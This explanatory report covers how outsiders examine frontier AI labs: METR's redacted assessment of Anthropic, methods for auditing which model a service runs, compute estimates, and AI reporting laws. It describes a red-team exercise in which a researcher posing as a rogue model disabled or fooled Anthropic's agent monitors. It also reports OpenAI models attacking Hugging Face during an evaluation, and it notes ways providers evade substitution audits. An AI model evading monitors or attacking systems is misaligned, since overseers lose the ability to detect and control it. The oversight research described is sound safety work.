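METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. From these disclosures, readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on METR's word.

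The most important finding for the future is that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. He suspects that METR has a stronger case than the public one, which relies on the capability index, but was not allowed to publish it. He may be right, since METR's researchers had apparently not expected much acceleration before they went in, and what they saw changed their minds. The redacted evidence may be more informative than the index, but it may not be clearer. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it.

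Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, since details of how a leading company trains its models would help its competitors. It was also convenient for Anthropic, which was two weeks from selling shares to the public and whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, relate the findings to both events. A headline about models improving twice as fast would not obviously hurt the company with investors, and it supported Amodei's argument. Anthropic therefore deserves less credit for allowing this conclusion to be published than it would for an admission that harmed it.

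### How long Anthropic had Mythos 5.2

METR's assessment uses code names for internal models, one of which can be matched to a product. METR (2026) identifies the version of Claude Mythos 5.2 it tested as the assessment's "Model 3 Early". METR's observations on that version date from 23 September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, so the company had a version of the model at least 47 days before its customers did.

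The true lead was longer, because METR needed time to run its tests. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access for each of two other tests in the same period, of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If it did the same here, the snapshot existed by about 9 September, two months before the release. But the snapshot was called "Early", and Anthropic may have kept training the model after METR tested it. In that case, nobody had the finished Mythos 5.2 in September.

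METR thought even the early version of Mythos 5.2 was a "substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", judging mainly by a competition to train a small language model quickly and by what Anthropic told it. Fable 5.1, the model the public could use, had gone on sale on 1 September, and METR was writing up its notes on the successor 22 days later.

A delay of a given length also costs the public more when progress is faster. If Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, 47 days were worth

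47 × 1.9 ≈ 89 days

of progress at the earlier rate. This uses an average over the year and says nothing exact about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a comparable model, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the lead has since halved, because 47 days is only a minimum.

### The August risk report

Anthropic had already disclosed an internal model with no public counterpart. Its risk report of 14 August, which covers the period up to 15 July, mentions an unreleased "Model 2" that the company does not plan to sell, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In mid-July, the best Claude model available to the public was Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. A model kept inside the company need not be better than the ones it sells. It may cost too much to run, or it may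 behave badly, as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did. The disclosure is good evidence that a company's product pages do not show all its models, but much weaker evidence of how capable the unreleased ones are.

The 186-page report rates several kinds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security specialist's point of view, finds that Anthropic is noticeably less confident in that rating than before. Anthropic's best tests of the relevant skills had become too easy for its models, so a high score no longer showed how far a model was from being able to do the research alone.

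The Next Web considered a different disclosure more serious. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations with Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months, so it could have honestly given a wrong account of its internal models during that time. The contractors had a less restricted version than the public did, apparently without anyone having decided that they should.

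#### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR received both the private and public versions of Anthropic's Risk Report and reviewed the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

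The disagreement is partly about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In public, the company wrote that its research had sped up considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

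Nothing in the public sentence was false, but 1.97 and 1.2 are both below 2, and only someone who had also seen the private version could tell which estimate Anthropic meant. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not giving its official position, went further after the November assessment came out. Based on the assessment and Anthropic's scaling policy, she thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

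METR had found problems with the previous report as well. In February, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it based on the report alone. Anthropic then prepared a corrected version of the report.

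### What a short test can establish

Before a release, METR usually gets much less access than it had in the autumn. It uses the model through an API, the interface that business customers use, and has to finish its tests in a couple of weeks.

In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR ran out of difficult tasks before it could put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged that Mythos 5 was "roughly on-trend" and probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. It wrote that a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

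Five months later, with access to the company's records, METR found that the trend itself had probably steepened. The two results are compatible, because a test of one model can show roughly where it stands but not whether the pace has changed. Detecting that requires comparing a series of models, some of which the public never sees.

The two evaluations METR published in September relied more on the company. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its view mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and supplemented this with its own tests over ten business days. METR (2026) also had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It said it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies and had not assessed the model's alignment. As METR's own tests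 become less able to measure the strongest models, its short evaluations depend increasingly on numbers it can't check. Anthropic may also review and edit these summaries before METR signs off on them.

In the spring, METR tried an approach between the two. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR examined whether such agents might act against the company that runs them. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, the four companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no say over its conclusions. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. The contrast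 with November is probably due to the subject, since the speed of research is closer to a trade secret than the behaviour of an agent is.

The pilot also produced one of the few findings that required an inspector on site. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting as a rogue model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if Anthropic had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as it can with a model's written reasoning, it would have caught the attempt almost at once. METR concluded that evading the monitors in this way would be very hard for the models of the time.

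### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow

OpenAI announced its own scheme in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways of examining what happens inside models. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

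With four groups, the others are more likely to notice what one overlooks, and specialists in model internals may find things that METR would miss in its interviews. But an agreed scope may prevent a group with permission to study deception in one model from investigating signs of a stronger one. Delay also matters more here than in most kinds of auditing. If Anthropic had been able to hold back METR's notes on Mythos 5.2 for two months, they would have come out after the product's release.

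Google DeepMind has published its own figures. Decrypt's October 2026 story, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant acceleration from AI. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

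Something may have changed between October and late November, or he may have been using the term loosely. Outsiders can't tell which, because no outside group has examined this index as METR examined Anthropic's. Comparing the two companies' indexes also wouldn't show which company is speeding up, because each chose its own benchmarks. Such choices can change the result considerably, and METR's figure was lower, at 1.4, when it included other developers.

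The arrangements differ most in who controls what the public reads:

| Arrangement | What the outsiders can examine | Control over publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's short tests of Claude models | The model, through an API; scores and answers from Anthropic | Anthropic can edit; METR signs off | No payment to METR |
| METR's spring pilot at four companies | Internal models and their reasoning; some non-public evidence | Companies choose which non-public evidence comes out | No payment to METR |
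| METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic | Internal records, scores and about 15 employees | Anthropic can redact anything non-public; METR can disclose that it did | No payment; free use of Claude |
| METR staff in Anthropic's offices | Internal tools, with access like an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions | No payment to METR |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | More limited rights to publish than METR has | Anthropic |
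| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever each agreement covers | OpenAI can redact and request delays | METR takes no payment; unclear for the rest |
| Google DeepMind's own index | Nothing beyond what the company publishes | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |

METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said at the time that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how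 they should report it.

### What inspectors could miss

An obvious objection is that inspectors see only what the company shows them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and too close to the people it inspects, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also houses some of them. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit.

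Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have the legal authority to demand documents, while METR can only request them. If Anthropic refuses, METR can only report the refusal or leave. Either would embarrass Anthropic, which has publicly promised access. The risk of embarrassment may ordinarily be enough to make the company cooperate, but it is least likely to be enough when the company has something important to hide.

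The record on independence is more mixed. METR has published criticisms that an inspector eager to please would have left out, such as the miscounted survey answer and the threshold that Anthropic may have crossed. But in both reviews METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the overall level of risk, so it has not yet had to tell a company it was inspecting that a model was too dangerous to use. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that people question the state of the science as well as the field's independence, and better funding rules would help only with independence.

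How much a company can hide from people in its offices depends largely on how many employees know about it. Suppose a share *p* of the staff know of a secret model, and inspectors talk to *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that they meet at least one who knows is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With fifteen interviews, the chance that at least one interviewee knows is 96% if a fifth of the staff know, but 14% if one in a hundred does. These shares are invented, and the formula overstates the inspectors' chances, since a company can suggest whom to interview and an employee who knows may not mention it. But a model should still be harder to hide when more of the staff know about it. One that most of the company uses every day would be very hard to conceal from six people with staff accounts and desks nearby. Brinsa considers the date on which a model became available to most employees one of the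 most useful facts in METR's assessment. It is also one of the hardest for a company to falsify, because so many people would remember it.

Large training runs are difficult to hide for a similar reason. They take up chips that other teams want, and they leave traces in computing records, budgets and staff plans. An inspector with all of these records can compare them, so a company trying to deceive METR would have to falsify them consistently. A model known only to a small team, a variant made by retraining an existing model with little computing power, or a special arrangement with one customer would leave much less evidence. After reviewing an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

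Some facts are unknown even to the company. Interviews in 2025 would not have revealed that filters were missing from the contractors' conversations, because everyone at Anthropic apparently believed the filters were running. An evaluator with access to the systems might have found the fault by sending a forbidden question through the contractors' tools, but only if someone had thought to try it. For finding faults like this, an employee's level of access is more useful than even a complete set of documents.

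It does little for outside readers, who depend on what the inspectors are allowed to publish. In October, the reported terms let Anthropic require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The assessment published three weeks later was subject to a right to redact anything non-public, and most of the best evidence was redacted. Future reports by the six may have better terms. For the existing report, Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then read the redacted evidence without the company's consent, though it might have its own reasons not to publish it.

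## What tests of a public model can and cannot show

An outsider can tell fairly reliably whether two services run the same model by sending both thousands of questions and comparing the answers. Researchers developed these methods to check on companies that rent out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. Customers can't see whether a company has substituted something cheaper to run, such as a smaller model or a quantised version of the right one, with its weights stored less precisely to save memory.

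### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time, and one odd answer proves nothing. Models differ in how often they give each possible answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned the customer's suspicion into a statistical question about those frequencies.

The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, such as Meta's published weights running on the auditor's own machine. The null hypothesis is that both draw their answers from one distribution, so that for every prompt *x* and possible answer *y*,

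P(*y* | *x*) = Q(*y* | *x*)

where P belongs to the reference and Q to the service. The auditor gives up this assumption only if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

To measure the difference, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a score *k* for how similar two answers to the same prompt are. They found that a very simple score works well, namely the number of positions at which both answers have the same token. The distance is then

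MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

where *p* and *p*′ are two separate answers from the reference, *q* and *q*′ are two from the service, and E is the average over such pairs. If the distributions are the same, a service answer resembles a reference answer as closely as two reference answers resemble each other, and the terms cancel. The reverse doesn't quite hold. Two models could use the same words equally often at each position and still combine them differently, and this score would miss that.

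Two samples from the same model will differ a little, so the auditor needs a threshold. The auditor can set one by pooling all the answers, repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups, and computing the distance between the groups each time. The p-value is the share of these random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis only when the p-value is below 5% will wrongly accuse an honest service at most about 5% of the time.

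As an invented example, suppose that the only prompt is "Name a fruit" and that every answer is one word. The reference answers "apple" four times out of four, while the service answers "apple" once and "pear" three times. Let *k* be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Every pair of reference answers matches, as do three of the six pairs of service answers and 4 of the 16 mixed pairs, so the distance is

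1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.0

There are 70 ways to split the eight answers into two groups of four. Ten of them put all the pears in one group, which again gives a distance of 1.0, and the other 60 give a smaller distance. The p-value is therefore 10/70, or 14%, so the auditor can't reject the null hypothesis, even though the two sets of answers look very different. With twice as many answers in the same proportions, the p-value falls to 90/12,870, or 0.7%, and the auditor can reject it.

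The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. With 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten answers to each, the MMD test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation (rounding the model's weights) and watermarking (hiding a statistical signal in the text). Its power was much lower against the mildest quantisation. When Gao and colleagues compared entirely different models, the test detected the difference every time, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

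In another experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B a little further on computer code and then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the training data, the test could already distinguish the retrained model from the original more than half the time, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. Retraining a model on one subject seems to change its output on unrelated subjects too. An auditor who could sample both the public GPT-5.5 and the separately trained GPT-5.5-Cyber could therefore probably tell them apart without asking about hacking.

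### The first audit of commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each of which claimed to run one of four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged a service only if it differed from the claimed model at both of two common levels of precision, and 11 did.

Perplexity's services failed every test. On the Wikipedia task, its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All the services from Microsoft's Azure and from Together AI passed. (Percy Liang co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this, and adds that the company did not see the results before publication.)

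A company's version could fail a test because of an error in the software that picks each word, or because of a deliberate change that most customers would welcome. A failure therefore doesn't prove that the company cheated or that its version is worse. The measured distance between versions was only moderately related to differences in their accuracy on a set of programming problems (R² = 0.39).

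### Providers that try to avoid detection

A provider that expects an audit can make it much harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of doing so. The simplest is to send only some requests to a cheaper model. When a quantised version answered 20% of requests, the MMD test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider can also watch for well-known test questions and have the genuine model answer those.

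Other obvious checks did no better. An auditor can't rely on asking a model what it is, because a line in the system prompt can make Google's Gemma answer that it is Llama. Models also rarely gave their own size correctly. Benchmarks failed to detect quantisation. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantised version 77.8%.

Honest providers running the same model can also give different answers. Cai and colleagues set several services to always pick the most likely word, which should remove randomness, and compared the answers to 100 prompts with those from their own copies of the same models. None matched exactly, because chips and software differ in how they round numbers. A test strict enough to catch every substitution would therefore also flag many honest providers.

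Token probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each word was, are much more informative than the text. But the provider has to release them, and the auditor needs the model's weights to compute the correct values for comparison. Anthropic did not offer token probabilities when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, and nobody outside the company has Claude's weights.

### Newer tests

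*DiFR* (2025) contrasts two approaches. One, which includes the MMD test, checks whether the answers fit the reference model's distribution. In the other, the provider and the auditor share the seed that fixes the model's random choices, so the auditor can rerun a request and compare the answers almost token by token. The second approach is far stricter, but the auditor needs the provider's cooperation and a copy of the model.

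Most of the 2026 work is about relays, companies that resell access to models such as Claude and GPT. The auditor doesn't have these models' weights but can use the developer's own service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) tests models on facts at the limit of their knowledge, where even similar models tend to differ. In tests on 16 commercial services, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a relay money and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. With so few honest comparisons, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%, which would matter to anyone who planned to accuse relays publicly.

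Partial substitution has also become easier to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of requests a relay diverts, using only the text it returns. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates this share by comparing the relay with a stored fingerprint of the model it claims to sell. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for ordinary variation between honest providers, then looks for answers that are still unusual. It cleared all 26 plain honest services in its trial, and a few hundred queries, costing a few cents, are enough for it to detect a substitution that affects 10% of requests. This is a clear advance on the 2024 test, though the two results aren't directly comparable because a different model is easier to notice than a quantised copy of the right one.

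### Proving which model answered

A provider could also attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. It would first publish a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. Each proof would then show that those weights produced the answer from the customer's prompt. Anyone could check the proof, and forging one would be practically impossible.

Such proofs could settle whether Fable and Mythos have the same weights. If Anthropic tied the answers of both products to one commitment, customers would no longer have to take its word. But the proof would need to cover the whole calculation, starting from the prompt as the customer wrote it. Otherwise Anthropic could rewrite the prompt or adjust the model's activations.

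The obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. Cai and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that by 2024 could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. These systems have probably become faster since, but frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and a chat service has to answer within seconds.

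Secure hardware slows a model down less. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area and sign a statement of which software and weights they loaded. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B this way on one chip. Text generation slowed by about 15% with a single request, but by less than 3% with 64 requests at a time, which is closer to how a busy service works. The customer then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider, and the provider still has to agree to the arrangement.

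### Models that nobody outside has sampled

All of these tests compare a service with something the auditor already has, such as weights, earlier answers or a published fingerprint, so they can reveal changes in a public model. An auditor who saved a few hundred of Fable's answers in September could repeat the prompts in December to find out whether the model had changed without notice. Two customers could compare their answers to check whether Anthropic gives them the same version, if their accounts have the same system prompt and settings.

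But MMD compares samples from two distributions, so an auditor who can't sample from one of them can't calculate it. Even if the public Fable passed every test in this section, the results wouldn't show whether Anthropic has stronger models inside the company, or how many.

Testing Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had on sale, could not have shown that the company had at least one stronger unreleased model. Outsiders know this because on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that included some of its unreleased models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). There were three, dated August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on the post. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

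### Telling a hidden limit from ordinary weakness

A harder case is a public model that does badly at something because its developer has secretly limited it, as Anthropic did for two days with Fable 5's help on AI development. An auditor can sample the model but has no unrestricted version to compare it with. Fable 5's limit was in place from launch, so there were no earlier answers for comparison either.

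A general audit would almost certainly have missed it. At the expected rate of 0.03% of traffic, the chance that even one of 250 ordinary requests would have met the limit is

1 − 0.9997²⁵⁰ ≈ 7%

and one weakened answer among 250 would not have stood out. *API-TAIL* needs a few hundred requests to detect a change that affects 10% of traffic, which is more than 300 times as common. The auditor has to guess which subject the developer has limited and concentrate on it.

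An auditor who suspects that a public model has been restricted on AI development work could test this with an experiment. Suppose the auditor takes 200 programming problems from AI development and rewrites each one so that it requires the same code but appears to be about weather simulation. The model attempts each problem once, with the version chosen at random. If it solves 45 of 100 in the original wording and 65 of 100 in disguise, the gap is 20 points, with a standard error of about 7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A model that was just bad at this kind of programming should do about equally badly on both versions.

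The disguised problems might be easier, so the auditor should also test other companies' models on both versions. If those models show a gap of 3 points, about 17 points of the audited model's gap remain unexplained. Even that would not prove a deliberate limit, since the model might have had more weather code in its training data. A well-made limit might also detect the problem despite the disguise, in which case both scores would be low and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model was weak.

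Ordinary settings can also produce misleading results. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can hide the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A high temperature lowers benchmark scores, so a low score could mean a substituted model or just a high temperature. Temperature should affect most subjects, though, so a weakness in only one subject is better evidence of a deliberate limit. The experiment can provide evidence for or against a hidden limit, but confirming one would probably take an admission or an inspector with access to the company's systems.

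### Estimating a model from its computing power

Since tests can't reach unreleased models, people often reason from what a company can't easily hide, such as its data centres, its spending and the dates of its releases. The usual starting point is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. A common approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Companies such as Anthropic publish neither, so outsiders have to estimate both.

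Kaplan's post allows a rare check on public estimates of training compute. He wrote that these estimates had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes training after pretraining.

One of the people who had published an estimate was Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The day after Kaplan's post, in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he explained what he now thought had gone wrong. Applying the formula to his old and new assumptions gives:

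| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Operations | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

Together, the two mistakes make the estimate about four times too high, though neither looks large alone. He overestimated the model's size by a factor of less than 1.5 and the data per parameter by a factor of two. The error in size counts twice because he assumed that a bigger model also gets more data. He had worked out the size partly from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margin, which also required him to guess how efficiently it uses its chips.

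The revised figure isn't confirmed either. Nesov chose assumptions that would bring it under the limit Anthropic had just announced, and many other combinations would do the same. Kaplan's statement also allows for large exceptions, since "most" models could exclude the strongest ones, and Nesov thinks Fable 5 probably did take more than 10²⁶ operations. The statement therefore shows the direction in which outsiders tend to be wrong. If Nesov is right that the Opus models are among the ones Kaplan meant, it also suggests an error of at least a factor of three for Opus. But it doesn't give a correction that outsiders could apply to the next model.

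#### From compute to ability

Even an accurate figure for compute would not show what a model can do. In the numbers that 机器之心 reports, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), meaning that it predicted text better before post-training. But o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index (149 against 137) because OpenAI had put it through much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

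The mistake about Anthropic's compute also affects the argument about secret state programmes. If good models need only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a 90-day run would take about 10,000 chips on the earlier assumptions, instead of 32,000, and would be easier to hide. The LessWrong user backslashN thought this was very bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring computing power. Nesov was less alarmed because he guessed that a model as good as Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the better methods that became available in 2026. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

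### Buildings, budgets and release dates

A data centre's power supply sets a ceiling on what it can train. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site that draws 100 megawatts can run about 71,000 chips, and on the same assumptions as before they could perform

71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶

operations in 90 days. An observer who can estimate the site's power from satellite photographs can therefore be fairly sure that it didn't train a model with 10²⁷ operations that quarter. But it might have trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶, or twenty small ones, or spent the whole time answering customers' questions. The ceiling also applies only to that site, and a company can rent chips elsewhere.

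Total spending has the same weakness. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. That is less than 2% of the quarter's bill, so someone who knew only the total couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made no such runs that quarter or several. A breakdown of the total would help much more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company has begun to publish.

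Release dates and public scores are easier to collect, and they show trends in what companies sell. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that improvement in the best scores on Epoch's own index sped up by 90% in April 2024. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models.

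Trends in public models can be used to guess how capable the models behind them are, but the guess may be well off. Fable 5 scored 169.9 on Anthropic's index in June and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November, a gain of 9.5 points in 153 days. Someone who assumed that Anthropic's usual lead was 47 days, its minimum lead with Mythos 5.2, would have expected its best internal model to be about 3 points ahead of Fable 5.2. The actual gap was 6.9 points, more than twice that estimate and equal to about 111 days of progress at the same pace.

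Outsiders also learn little from a release about how many large models a company has trained. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training, not a new model trained from scratch. If so, several launches came from one pretraining run. Gaps between releases are just as ambiguous. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Without that announcement, an outsider who noticed a late launch in 2027 might have concluded that Anthropic had run into technical trouble or was keeping the new model for itself.

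## Reporting laws, public records and whistleblowers

METR can examine Anthropic's internal models only with Anthropic's permission, but a law can require a company to report on its internal models. The main laws that might require this are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. They differ most in whether a company must start reporting when it uses a model or when it sells one.

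| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Internal use | Regular summaries of risk assessments | Largely follows California | Mostly outside the law until the model is on the market |
| Who gets the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
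| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

### California's rule on internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier model developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of "catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real supervision, or evading control.

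The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. The law doesn't specify what an assessment must contain. A developer can't easily skip assessments altogether, because it must publish and follow a framework that covers internal use, but it writes that framework itself.

Very few people will read the summaries, because the Office of Emergency Services may show them only to staff with a specific need to know and they are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must produce yearly anonymised figures on safety incidents, but not on internal use. The reporting law also lets officials forward incident reports to the legislature or the federal government, but doesn't mention forwarding these summaries. The public therefore can't know how many summaries the office had received by December 2026.

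The largest fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more because it also applies to unreleased models. It would probably not cover a literally true statement like Anthropic's in August that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

#### Models below the threshold

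SB 53 counts the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A helpful-only version of a covered model is therefore also covered, however little extra training it took.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan, so the law's duties don't apply to them. Even if one larger model, perhaps Fable 5, makes Anthropic a frontier developer, the company doesn't have to send the state summaries about its internal use of the smaller ones.

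IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news story, reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes his criticism of the present threshold more credible. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify them. Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify, as the fourfold error in Nesov's estimate for Opus suggests.

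#### The Hugging Face attack

The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face while being evaluated. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state found the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold. McCandlish blames the law's compute limit. The definition of a reportable incident would probably have been an obstacle anyway, since most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto a broader bill in 2024.

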